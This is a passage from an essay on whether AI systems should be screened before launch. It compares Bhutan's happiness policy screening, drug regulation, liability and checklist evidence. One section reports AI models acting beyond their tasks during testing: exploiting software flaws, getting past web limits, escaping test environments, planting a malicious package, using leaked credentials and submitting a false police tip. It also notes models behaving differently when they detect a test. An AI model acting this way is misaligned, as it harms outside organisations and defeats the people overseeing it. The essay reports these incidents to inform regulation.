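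Tutt replies mainly with the history of American drug regulation. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. The FDA held up approval for about a year because the evidence did not support the company's claims, and during the delay doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress then tightened the rules on trials. Tutt thinks AI will follow the same pattern of disaster and response unless a regulator exists first.

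The thalidomide case supports him, but it is awkward for anyone who promises a fast regulator. The FDA delayed the drug by asking for better evidence, and in that time other people discovered that it caused birth defects. A deadline of a few weeks might have let the drug through. The delay also worked partly because other countries were already using thalidomide and people there were being harmed. If every country had waited, they might have learned nothing until someone ran a proper trial.

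The harm from delay therefore depends on what the regulator does with the time and how broad the approval is. Delaying one use of a model, such as diagnosing patients, loses the benefit of that use, while delaying the model itself loses the benefits of all its uses. Critics have the second case in mind, and MONITOR would create it by licensing models before release. Tutt's conditional approvals would reduce the loss, but they are easier to enforce for a car on a highway than for a chatbot that will answer questions on any subject.

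Setting a deadline for the regulator can let models be released without evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. The requirement would therefore be weakest when developers were releasing models fastest. If the centre could finish ten evaluations in time and developers submitted fifteen models, five would be released without an evaluation.

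Malgieri and Pasquale suggest funding the regulator through fees, as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA. They would have it start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. This would spare most start-ups, but they concede that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its systems are. A start-up with few staff could do serious harm by grading students or sorting people by biometric data, so they would rather give small providers lighter duties than exempt them completely.

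Capture, in which the companies end up steering their regulator, is harder to answer. Big companies can pay lawyers and survive a long wait, while university labs and open-source developers often can't. The AI Now Institute is sympathetic to the FDA model but also sees this risk. Its *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing laws. Fees might make capture worse, since the agency's budget would depend on companies whose systems it might have to refuse.

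Tutt admits that a powerful agency runs this risk but argues that the more likely alternative is "incoherence and inaction". He adds that state legislatures can be captured too, and that two agencies with overlapping powers are harder to capture than one. These are reasonable points about agency design, but they do little to help an open-source developer who has to pay for a safety study.

The White House framework suggests that a country can give incumbents an advantage even without a licensing law. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that only big companies had read the framework and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that knows the test can prepare for it. Publishing the test would remove that advantage, but it would also let every company train its model to pass. Secret questions drawn from public standards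 may be the best compromise. Bhutan's ministries all received the same form, and its thresholds were not secret.

### A regulator of what people read

Unlike most products that need a licence, chatbots communicate with their users, so a regulator that can refuse them has some control over what millions of people read. China shows how a government can use that control. The first group in the Chinese standard includes ordinary concerns about violence and terrorism, but it also makes criticism of the political system a reason to fail. Even the test for excessive refusals includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a service has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

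Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the censorship comes from the list of risks. A country could keep the question bank and the pass marks but test only for risks such as help with weapons, leaks of personal data or dangerous medical advice. However, once the procedure exists, changing the list is easier than creating the procedure was. A government that wanted chatbots to describe its record more favourably could add "social harmony" or "misinformation" to the list, and either addition would look harmless.

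Malgieri and Pasquale respond to the free speech objection to licensing. They compare a licence to a parade permit, which protects public safety without silencing the marchers. They also cite a case about Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed a constitutional right to collect and analyse people's images. An Illinois court applied a less demanding test to the state's biometric privacy law because the law did not favour any viewpoint.

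The comparison works for face recognition and most of the other systems they discuss, such as credit scores and hiring programs. It is weaker for a chatbot, because a chatbot's safety test consists largely of reading its answers. An official who grants a parade permit should consider the route and the crowd's size, but must not ask what the banners will say. An American regulator could probably defend a rule against instructions for making a nerve agent. It would have much more trouble defending a rule about how a chatbot should describe the president, and the law creating the regulator would need to prohibit such tests in advance.

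## The view that launch is the wrong moment to judge an AI system

A pass mark and a licence both require someone to judge a system's effects before the public uses it. Scholars of impact assessment distrust this judgement because it depends so much on who makes it and what the company tells them. Advocates of lighter regulation think it is mostly guesswork, and would rather let companies launch and then make them pay for any harm. The two groups want very different laws, but both claim that people learn what an AI system does to them mainly by using it.

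### Who decides what counts as an impact

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that assessors and the people they answer to construct impacts together, rather than discover them, by choosing which consequences to measure and who may demand changes because of them. A company may then pick numbers that make sense internally but have little to do with the harm people suffer. Suppose assessors define a hiring program's impact as the difference between the shares of men and women it selects, and a qualified woman goes four months without a wage because the program misread her CV. The company could bring the difference down to zero by rejecting more of the qualified men, but she would still be out of work.

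In her summary of the paper for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), Iga Kozlowska draws two requirements from it. The impacts in an assessment should be as close as possible to the harms, and some forum must be able to make the developer change the system. Bhutan did fairly well on both. People notice stress and lost time with family in their own lives, and the Commission could withhold its endorsement until a ministry revised its draft. But officials could still redefine a variable. In the guide for health planners, for example, time with family became a question about space for joint families.

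Access to knowledge is a harder problem. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that regulators need to understand how technology companies work for their documentation rules to succeed. Only a system's creators have the expertise and information that an assessment requires, so companies will always have some discretion over the result, and the rules will not work without their cooperation. Selbst warns that commercial incentives can undermine this cooperation.

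Outside evaluators of an AI model can depend on its developer for much of their evidence. In September 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1, a version of the American company Anthropic's AI model Claude. METR relied mainly on earlier background research and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). It ran only a few tests of its own, for which it had ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text. A Bhutanese evaluator, by contrast, could read an entire draft policy in a few days and had the same text as the ministry.

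These scholars still see a role for assessment. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats it as a relationship between a developer, a government agency that receives the developer's account, and the public. Where that relationship is missing, outsiders have to rely on adversarial audits, which test a system without its owner's help. The paper suggests that the rise of such audits may be a symptom of an "accountability vacuum". Selbst wants regulators to look for "pause points" in development, when a company can most easily hand over information. Some would come long before launch.

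### Making companies pay afterwards

Advocates of lighter regulation also start from the fact that companies know the most about their products, but they would let a company decide when its product is ready and make it pay for whatever goes wrong. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to fix every flaw that is cheaper to fix than to leave. Useful products reach people sooner, and courts deal with injuries that have happened instead of ones that officials have predicted. A general duty to compensate people can also cover harms that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

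Legal liability works only if harm reliably leads to payment. Suppose a flaw will cause $10 million of harm and would cost $2 million to fix. A company that expects to pay the full $10 million will fix it. If victims can prove and recover only a tenth of their losses, the company expects to pay $1 million and saves money by leaving the flaw in place. Tutt objects to relying on the courts because responsibility is often unclear and many harms are small and spread out. Both are reasons to expect low recovery. A legislature could shift the burden of proof to the developer or make insurance compulsory. That would help people with large, provable losses, but somebody who feels slightly more stressed after a year of using a chatbot would still be unlikely to sue.

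### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980) gave the best-known account of this problem in *The social control of technology*, calling it the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's development, nobody can foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and daily life that it is hard to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects depend on the products companies make with it and on how people adjust their behaviour, so at first there is little to study. By the time there is plenty of evidence, many people have a stake in keeping the technology as it is. For example, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up.

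The first half of the dilemma supports the advocates of liability, but the second half counts against them, because a society that waits for harm to appear may no longer be able to correct the cause easily. Italy's regulator discovered this when it blocked a companion chatbot that people had come to depend on. Collingridge gave up on better prediction and instead recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they turned out badly.

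*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that history refutes the dilemma if it is taken literally to mean that nobody can control any technology. Regulators have reduced pollution from new industrial processes because they were already familiar with the pollutants. Civil aviation is very safe, although its systems are too complex to analyse fully, because engineers built in several layers of protection and the industry tracks even minor failures. According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when they work through a previously unknown mechanism, depend heavily on how people respond, or come from a loosely defined technology with many uses, such as artificial intelligence.

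This gives a rough way to sort the rows of a checklist. A benefits chatbot could leak personal data in familiar ways, so testers can look for leaks before launch. If they have realistic cases, they can also check whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of claimants. Its effects on stress and time with family depend on how people use it after launch. Reviewers can still guess some of these effects from the business model. If a company earns money for every hour people spend with its chatbot, they can suspect without a trial that families will spend less time together. But the rows that make Bhutan's form distinctive are mostly the hardest to fill in before launch.

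Bhutan's screening tool was also hard to fill in for a housing policy, but Bhutan screened policies anyway. Critics of judging AI systems at launch therefore need to show that an AI system is harder to predict than a policy.

### How an AI system differs from a draft policy

A Bhutanese policy stayed the same after approval unless the ministry started again with a new concept note. AI models change much faster. METR published assessments of three successive versions of Mythos in June, September and November 2026, ten to twelve weeks apart, while Bhutan allowed about three months for the concept note alone. The November assessment was also partly out of date when it appeared, because METR (2026) had recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier, from an early snapshot of the model.

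An evaluator would have to score a model's safeguards as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), on its September release, describes one model in two forms. The public got Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users could get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. A screening panel could reasonably give the two forms different scores for misuse. If Anthropic later changed the safeguards, those scores might no longer apply, even if the model stayed the same.

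A ministry had to name the problem its policy was meant to solve, but a general chatbot has no single purpose. One person might use it for a tax return and another for company late at night. Evaluators would have to combine the effects of uses they could not list. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about smartphones, whose effects on road safety and teenagers' social lives depended on how people used them. A narrow system such as the benefits chatbot is easier to assess because it has a stated purpose, even if some claimants ask it about other things.

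One administration also usually carried out a policy, whereas thousands of organisations may deploy the same AI model, each with its own instructions, data and staff. The developer can test how often the model makes mistakes in a discharge letter, but it can't know whether the doctors at a particular hospital will read the letters before signing them. Finally, a draft policy is the same text whoever reads it, but a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively found.

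The critics are therefore right about general-purpose models, but less so about AI as a whole. A program that sorts visa files for one department and rarely changes is, in most of these respects, more like a Bhutanese policy than like a general chatbot.

### Effects that came before launch

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a system starts to affect people at launch. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude affected outside organisations during testing and the company's own work. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American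 government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Haiku 4.5 had been public since October 2025, but a screening of it as a product would probably still have missed this behavior, because no customer was using the model in this case.

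Other incidents did involve models before their release. Anthropic (2026) analysed four that occurred in cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In the case that most concerned the company, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

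Other organisations had similar trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 test runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

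So launch can be too late to assess an AI system. The incidents are a reason to treat a risky test as a project that needs its own approval, with questions about what the model can reach and who is watching it. They do not support waiting for harm and suing afterwards. Some organisations have since moved in this direction. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered their design. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

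The false tip also exposes a weakness in liability. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the event. People can't sue over something they have not noticed, and a company that expected a lawsuit would have had less reason to tell them.

### How well did testing predict the problems?

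The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of the four cybersecurity incidents, in which the company wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us" how severe the models' misbehaviour could be. Anthropic had already found and reported milder forms of the same two faults: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. But it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

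When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For two newer models the figure was about 30 per cent. Testers who knew what to look for could therefore reproduce the fault easily. Anthropic has added the exercise to its tests but thinks other gaps probably remain. It says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

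In other cases, the testers acknowledged that they could not make a prediction, so the honest answer on Bhutan's form would have been "do not know". In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use them to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Haiku 4.5, including blackmail and attempted murder, saying it did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

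These examples all concern one company's models, and the worst became public because something had gone wrong. They can't show how often testing catches a fault that would otherwise have reached the public. They also concern break-ins and other dramatic failures rather than effects on stress or family life. Researchers would have to compare scores from before launch with later surveys to find out whether anyone can predict those effects.

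Assessments made in hindsight can also miss or misread problems. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. In July it described the incidents mostly as operational failures, in which the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* explains that assessments after launch are uncertain because the assessor has to work out what the system caused, which can mean imagining a world in which nobody had deployed it. If loneliness rises in a town where many people use chatbots, the chatbots may have caused it, or lonely people may have turned to chatbots.

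### Judging a system more than once

Evaluators could answer these critics by keeping the assessment at launch but not treating it as final. Bhutan's Cabinet could have a heavily revised draft screened again. An AI screen would need to define which changes require a new screening, because letting companies decide would give them the discretion that worries Selbst. A new version number would be a poor trigger, since an internet connection, not an update, made the models in the cybersecurity exercises dangerous to outsiders. A benefits chatbot that gained the ability to submit claims would need a new screening even if its model had not changed, but one that only began writing more clearly might not. Evaluators could save time by rescoring only the rows that a change might affect.

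Staged release makes more of the effects observable before everyone is exposed to them. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives disastrous advice once in 10,000 conversations. In the earlier example's pilot, with 200 conversations a month, that would happen about once in four years, but in the full national service it would happen 200 times a month. If failures are independent and p is the chance of one in each conversation, the number of conversations needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one is about

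N ≈ 3 / p,

which is 30,000 here. A middle stage with 20,000 conversations a month would get there in six weeks, as long as somebody checked the advice. Staging works less well for slow effects. Six weeks would not reveal whether people gradually stop asking their relatives for help. It also doesn't help much if the developer can't withdraw the system afterwards, as when it has published the model for anyone to download.

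Incident reporting would let evaluators learn from uses that no pilot had covered. The reporting rules in California and New York cover only critical safety incidents, so a false tip that landed in a spam folder would probably not qualify. Aviation's record suggests that minor cases are also worth collecting. The Philadelphia tip did almost no damage, but it showed that a model with a vague task and web access might submit false information to the police. An evaluator who knew this could ask about it when a developer next proposed giving a model web access.

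The last reply is to penalize the proponent for unknown effects, as Bhutan's form did by giving "do not know" a low score. This rule would be severe for a general-purpose chatbot. A system with unknown effects on twelve of the 23 variables would fail even if it benefited the other eleven, because it would score 68 (12 × 2 + 11 × 4) against a threshold of 69. Honest evaluators might well have twelve unknowns before launch. If they can reduce that number only by letting people use the system, a strict pass mark would keep it off the market indefinitely or, more likely, tempt evaluators to tick "no effect" instead.

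The penalty for unknown effects makes more sense if failing leads to a limited trial instead of a refusal. A developer with too many unknowns could offer the system to a few thousand volunteers for six months, measure the effects it couldn't predict, and have the system scored again. Known harms would still count against the system, and the trial would need its own safeguards. The developer would have a reason to study the unknown effects, and any mistakes would affect fewer people while the system was still easy to withdraw.

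## Whether scoring a checklist changes the decision

Sending a system with too many unknown effects to a limited trial helps only if the people in charge would otherwise have launched it in full. Likewise, requiring a licence or assigning one of Canada's impact levels helps only if it changes what they do. If officials fill in a form and then do what they had already planned, the form has taken up their time and made the decision look more careful than it was. Every argument for screening rests on the assumption that officials don't usually do this. Bhutan's best-known evidence for it is a vote on whether to join the World Trade Organization (WTO).

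### The vote on the WTO

Twenty-four officers of the Commission discussed membership and voted 19 to 5 for joining. They then applied the screening tool to the question, and the result was 19 to 5 against. If both counts were votes, at least 14 of the 24 officers changed sides.

The tool could have changed officers' views on WTO membership by making them consider who would gain from it. Wangdi, of the Centre for Bhutan Studies, which designed the tool, argues against membership in *To Join or Not to Join WTO*. The paper cites an estimate that nearly 90 per cent of China's urban households gained from WTO membership, while more than three-quarters of rural households lost. Wangdi expected something similar in Bhutan, where about 65 per cent of workers were in agriculture and cheap imports could undercut them. An officer who may well favour trade in general still has to decide, when filling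 in the row on equity, whether richer or poorer people would gain more, and Wangdi's figures point towards a score of 1.

But the scoring method could also have produced the result. Officers who did not know how membership would affect stress or family life had to enter a 2, and such answers caused much of the shortfall in Penjore's hypothetical scores for the same question. If the second count was the number of score sheets below the threshold, an officer could be counted among the 19 against and still think that Bhutan should join.

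As an experiment, the vote has serious weaknesses. There was no control group that discussed membership a second time without the tool, so nobody can tell how many officers would have changed their minds with another hour to think. The officers also discussed membership before using the tool, and in the reverse order the discussion might have brought them back to favoring membership. All of them worked for the agency that ran the tool, and they could probably guess which result would make it look useful. The Commission itself reported the exercise, and an agency that had tried its tool on several questions would be most likely to report the one with a dramatic reversal.

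A better experiment would not have needed more people. Suppose the Commission had split the 24 officers at random into two groups of 12, one that used the tool and one that talked for the same length of time. Suppose also that ten officers in the first group and two in the second came out against joining. If the tool made no difference, the chance of at least ten of the 12 opponents landing in the first group would be

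(66 × 66 + 12 × 12 + 1) / 2,704,156 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 1 in 600. The bottom number is the number of ways to choose 12 officers from 24, and the top number is how many of those choices include at least ten opponents. So even a group this small could have given convincing evidence of an effect as large as the one the Commission reported.

It is also unclear whether the screening affected Bhutan's decision on joining the WTO. The Bhutanese's *Failure of Bhutan's GNH Economy* says that the government used the tool to assess membership, the result was negative, and Bhutan decided not to join for the time being. Wangdi, whose paper cites work from 2009, writes that the economic affairs ministry had finished the formalities but the government had not yet decided. BBS's *Expert consultation underway to assess WTO memberships* (2024) reported that Bhutan resumed work on joining in 2023 after a 15-year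 hiatus. The pause would therefore have begun in about 2008, the year Bhutan introduced the tool, and possibly before anyone had used it to assess membership. Bhutan might also have delayed without the tool, since governments can put off difficult decisions for years.

In August 2023, ten months after the Commission closed, the government revealed that it had approved joining the WTO. The next government proceeded more cautiously. In December 2024 its industry minister, Namgyal Dorji, said that Bhutan first had to weigh what membership would mean for Gelephu Mindfulness City, a new city planned in the south. By May 2026 officials had prepared 17 documents for the Cabinet to approve and send to the WTO, according to Business Bhutan's *Bhutan Revives WTO Push as 17 Key Accession Documents Near Submission* (2026). The documents included offers on how far Bhutan would open its markets. Such offers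 become legally binding once a country joins.

A lot else had changed by the time the Commission was gone, so it is unclear whether the tool had kept Bhutan out until then. The Diplomat's *Bhutan's Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (2024) cites shrinking foreign aid and the pandemic's damage to tourism, which employed more than a seventh of the population. The WTO also offers easier terms to the least developed countries, a group that Bhutan was leaving. The article describes the change of course as a sign that Bhutan may be willing to compromise on GNH, while Dorji says the documents reflect the country's own laws and development priorities. A second screening with the old form would have been an easy way to look into this disagreement, but the news reports do not mention one.

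### Two policies that passed

The results for actual policies are less dramatic. The national human resource development policy scored 70 and 73. Both scores are above 69, the threshold for the 2008 list of 23 variables, but well below 78, the threshold for the later list of 26. The Gross National Happiness Commission recorded the policy as approved in 2010, so officials presumably used the shorter list.

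A score of 70 is a narrow pass. Ten evaluators would have ticked 230 boxes in total, and the policy would have failed if eleven of those ticks had been one box lower. A checklist is most likely to change a decision when the result is this close, because a ministry can rescue its policy with one or two improvements. But the scores alone don't show whether the ministry made any.

The renewable energy policy passed by a wider margin, even though five variables, including corruption and stress, averaged below neutral in both screenings. In the Commission's exercise, eleven weak variables took about 5.0 points off the policy's score, and the strong ones added about 10.4. Assuming the Commission listed the five shared weaknesses in the same order as its chart, stress averaged 2.00, the score for "do not know".

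Officials had time to improve the weak variables, since *Towards environmental assessment of policy in Bhutan* still listed the draft as under review in 2012. Only a comparison of the drafts would show whether they used that time to address corruption and stress or to settle something else. A policy that passes with known weaknesses is a good test of a screening tool, because its proponent can then ignore them without risking rejection.

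### A policy that reportedly failed

The press reported that one draft of the mineral development policy had failed the screening, so the policy's later history could show how a bad score affects a policy. The ministry had drafted it in 2009. *Bhutan mineral development policy 2011* (Government of Bhutan, 2011) already acknowledged in its rationale that mining could harm communities and the environment, and that the government had to manage that risk for the well-being of all citizens.

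What happened next is hard to reconstruct. In an undated report, The Bhutanese wrote that the policy had passed and would soon go to the Cabinet, but officials at the Department of Geology and Mines had only heard this and had nothing in writing. In May 2016, a year after it was due, the policy still hadn't gone to the Cabinet, and the ministry was still consulting other agencies and the World Bank, according to BBS's *Draft Mineral Development Policy still not ready* (2016). The Cabinet approved the policy in 2017, and the minister launched it that May.

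The final mineral policy, as The Bhutanese's *Mineral Development Policy finally here* describes it, covers many of the effects listed on Bhutan's screening form. Companies need an environmental assessment before they get a lease, and they must assess and reduce harm to local communities. Those communities get a way to complain and a development fund. The policy also calls for an independent mining regulator, since one department had been both promoting and regulating the industry. BBS's *Mineral development policy announced* (2017) mentions a transparency provision meant to curb corruption.

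Mining companies gained too, because they can now hold a lease for as long as a mine is expected to be profitable, up to thirty years. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Mineral Development Policy* defines reclamation as restoring land to a "natural or economically usable state", in line with the mine's closure plan. A company might therefore be allowed to leave a building site where there had been a forest.

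If the failing score led to the new protections, the tool worked much as Tshiteem said it should, by adding things to a policy instead of rejecting it. But the protections could have come from elsewhere. The concern about communities and the environment was in the rationale by 2011, the World Bank gave advice, and the government changed in 2013. Over eight years, almost everyone with an objection had time to make it. A match between the lowest scores on the failed draft and the passages the ministry rewrote would be evidence that the tool influenced the policy.

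### Why there is no useful count of rejections

The Commission had approved 22 policies by June 2017, according to Sithey and colleagues, but they do not say how many it rejected, and there seems to be no public count. The 2012 conference paper listed 11 approved policies and forecast that the Commission would receive eight to ten proposals a year, of which the Cabinet would approve about five. At that rate the total would have been about 36 by mid-2017. The shortfall could mean that the screening was strict, but ministries may also have written fewer policies than expected, and the two sources may count approvals differently.

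Jacob also reports in *Bhutan's experiments with happiness* that a low score sent a draft back for revision, which may be why rejections were rare. *Gross National Happiness for the Global Goals* (2017), a report by the Royal Government of Bhutan and the United Nations in Bhutan, adds that further reviews followed until the policy was in line with GNH. To show how this approach treats side effects, the report gives the example of a new road that saves time and lets families visit each other more easily, but breaks up wildlife habitat and may cause landslides. The government could still build the road if it took measures to limit the damage.

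When proposals can be revised and screened again, almost all of them pass eventually unless their proponents give up. A better measure than the pass rate would be how many proposals changed between the first screening and the last, and by how much. That would still miss bad ideas that ministries dropped before scoring because they knew the form. A record with no rejections could therefore mean that everybody ignored the tool, or that it worked well enough that ministries only submitted good drafts.

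### What people involved in the policies said

Interviews can help tell these possibilities apart. For *GNH Policy Screening Tool*, Ugyel (2024) interviewed people who had helped write or carry out the Economic Development Policy 2016. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the Commission closed, so officials had less reason to defend its work, but they had to remember events from about six years earlier.

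Ugyel considers the tool innovative, but lists "window dressing, filtering, overloading and capabilities" among the issues he examines. Window dressing is the most worrying for anyone who wants to copy the tool. In a screening, it could mean that a ministry adds a paragraph on culture to raise a policy's score and changes nothing else. Overloading is also plausible when fifteen people must give written reasons for 330 scores. Both problems would probably be worse for an economic development policy than for an irrigation policy, because an economic development policy affects nearly every variable on the form.

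Kent Schroeder's *The Politics of Gross National Happiness* covers what happened after policies were approved. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 157 people from government, business, civil society and foreign donors who were carrying out policies on the media, tourism, farm roads and conflict between people and wildlife. The policy screening tool had been used extensively, but the tools for later stages were mostly missing. Nobody appeared to be using the draft project tool or the GNH check for local plans. Many officials saw no need for the GNH committees that each ministry was supposed to have, because they already sat on so many other committees.

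The four policies still mostly achieved their original aims. Schroeder attributes this to values that people at every level shared, such as balance, moderation and respect for all life. People argued about how to run things, but seldom about whether culture or the environment mattered. Several officials told him these values made the GNH tools unnecessary. Farm roads were a partial exception, because elected local governments were so keen to give communities the roads they wanted that they often built ones that would damage the environment in the long run.

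None of these four policies was on the Commission's 2011 list of screened policies, so they form a rough comparison group. They probably never went through the tool but still turned out largely as GNH would require, which is awkward for the tool's supporters. The comparison is rough because Schroeder chose policies that already combined several parts of GNH. A mining or trade policy would have been a harder test of shared values. He thinks the screening tool was a significant step towards settling differences while a policy was being written, but he studied how policies were carried out, so his research provides little direct evidence of that.

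### Checklists in operating theatres

Researchers have tested checklists much more thoroughly in surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and which operation they need, and later counts the sponges and needles. Two large studies compared results before and after hospitals started using checklists: *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014).

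| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

In the eight hospitals, the death rate fell by almost half. In Ontario, there were about 64 fewer deaths in 106,370 operations than the earlier death rate would have produced, a difference small enough to be chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. This rules out an improvement as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but a modest improvement is still possible.

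Neither study had a control group, a weakness they share with the WTO vote. Staff in the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were watching them, and they received training and feedback along with the checklist. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly constant use. But a nurse can tick every box even if nobody stopped to talk during the operation. Ontario's patients also had a much lower risk of dying to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

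Better evidence comes from two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent of operations. So a checklist can make surgery safer, but a government can't assume that ordering hospitals to use one will have that effect.

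### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software in advance.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a program selects 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 28 / 40 = 0.70. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the program, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

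Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the documents of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The employers without audits did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used this kind of software. The law also covers only programs that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company with an embarrassing impact ratio has a reason to decide that its recruiters make the real decisions, and job applicants cannot check.

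The city did little to find out whether companies were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about such software in two years, perhaps partly because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about it.

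New York's experience is therefore mostly evidence about whether companies fill in the form. Canada's departments were also slow to fill in theirs, even though they answer to the government that wrote the rule. Eighteen audits are too few to show whether a published ratio of 0.70 makes an employer change its software.

### When a checklist changes what people do

Surgical checklists have an advantage over Bhutan's form because the team can do most of their items on the spot. If nobody has given the patient antibiotics, someone can give them before the operation starts. An evaluator who gives a policy a 1 for stress has found a problem that someone else will have to fix, which may take months. AI systems need both kinds of item. No instruction that evaluators can carry out on the spot will prevent a chatbot from making people lonelier. But in the cybersecurity exercises that went wrong at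 Anthropic, the models were supposed to have no internet access, and an instruction to try to reach an outside website from the test environment, and to stop if it worked, might have prevented the break-ins.

A checklist's effect also depends on the motives of the people completing it. Everyone in an operating theatre wants the patient to survive, so a checklist mainly helps them remember what they already mean to do. But a ministry wants its policy approved, an employer wants to fill a job and an AI company wants to release its product, so each has a reason to choose the more favourable answer. These cases need a second scorer who does not share that motive, and dishonest answers must have worse consequences than honest ones. Bhutan formally had both safeguards, since the secretariat screened drafts separately and the Commission could withhold its endorsement. New York's employers choose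 their own auditors, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Screening also has to happen while the proponent can still choose an alternative. Bhutan's officials found that ministries with a nearly finished draft looked for ways to reduce its harms and seldom considered a different policy. A developer that has already trained a model and announced a launch date will probably do the same. It might add a warning about heavy use, whereas an earlier screening could have led it to drop the feature that keeps people talking to the model.

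A government that introduced a screen for AI could test whether it worked by having departments start in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did. Before each screening, the proponent would record what it planned to launch and when. The government could then compare those plans with what the department launched, and do the same for departments that had not started screening yet. If both groups changed their plans equally often, the screen would be having little effect. The comparison would have to begin with the first departments, because once all of them were using the form, there would be no unscreened departments left for comparison.

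## What depends on Bhutan being one small state

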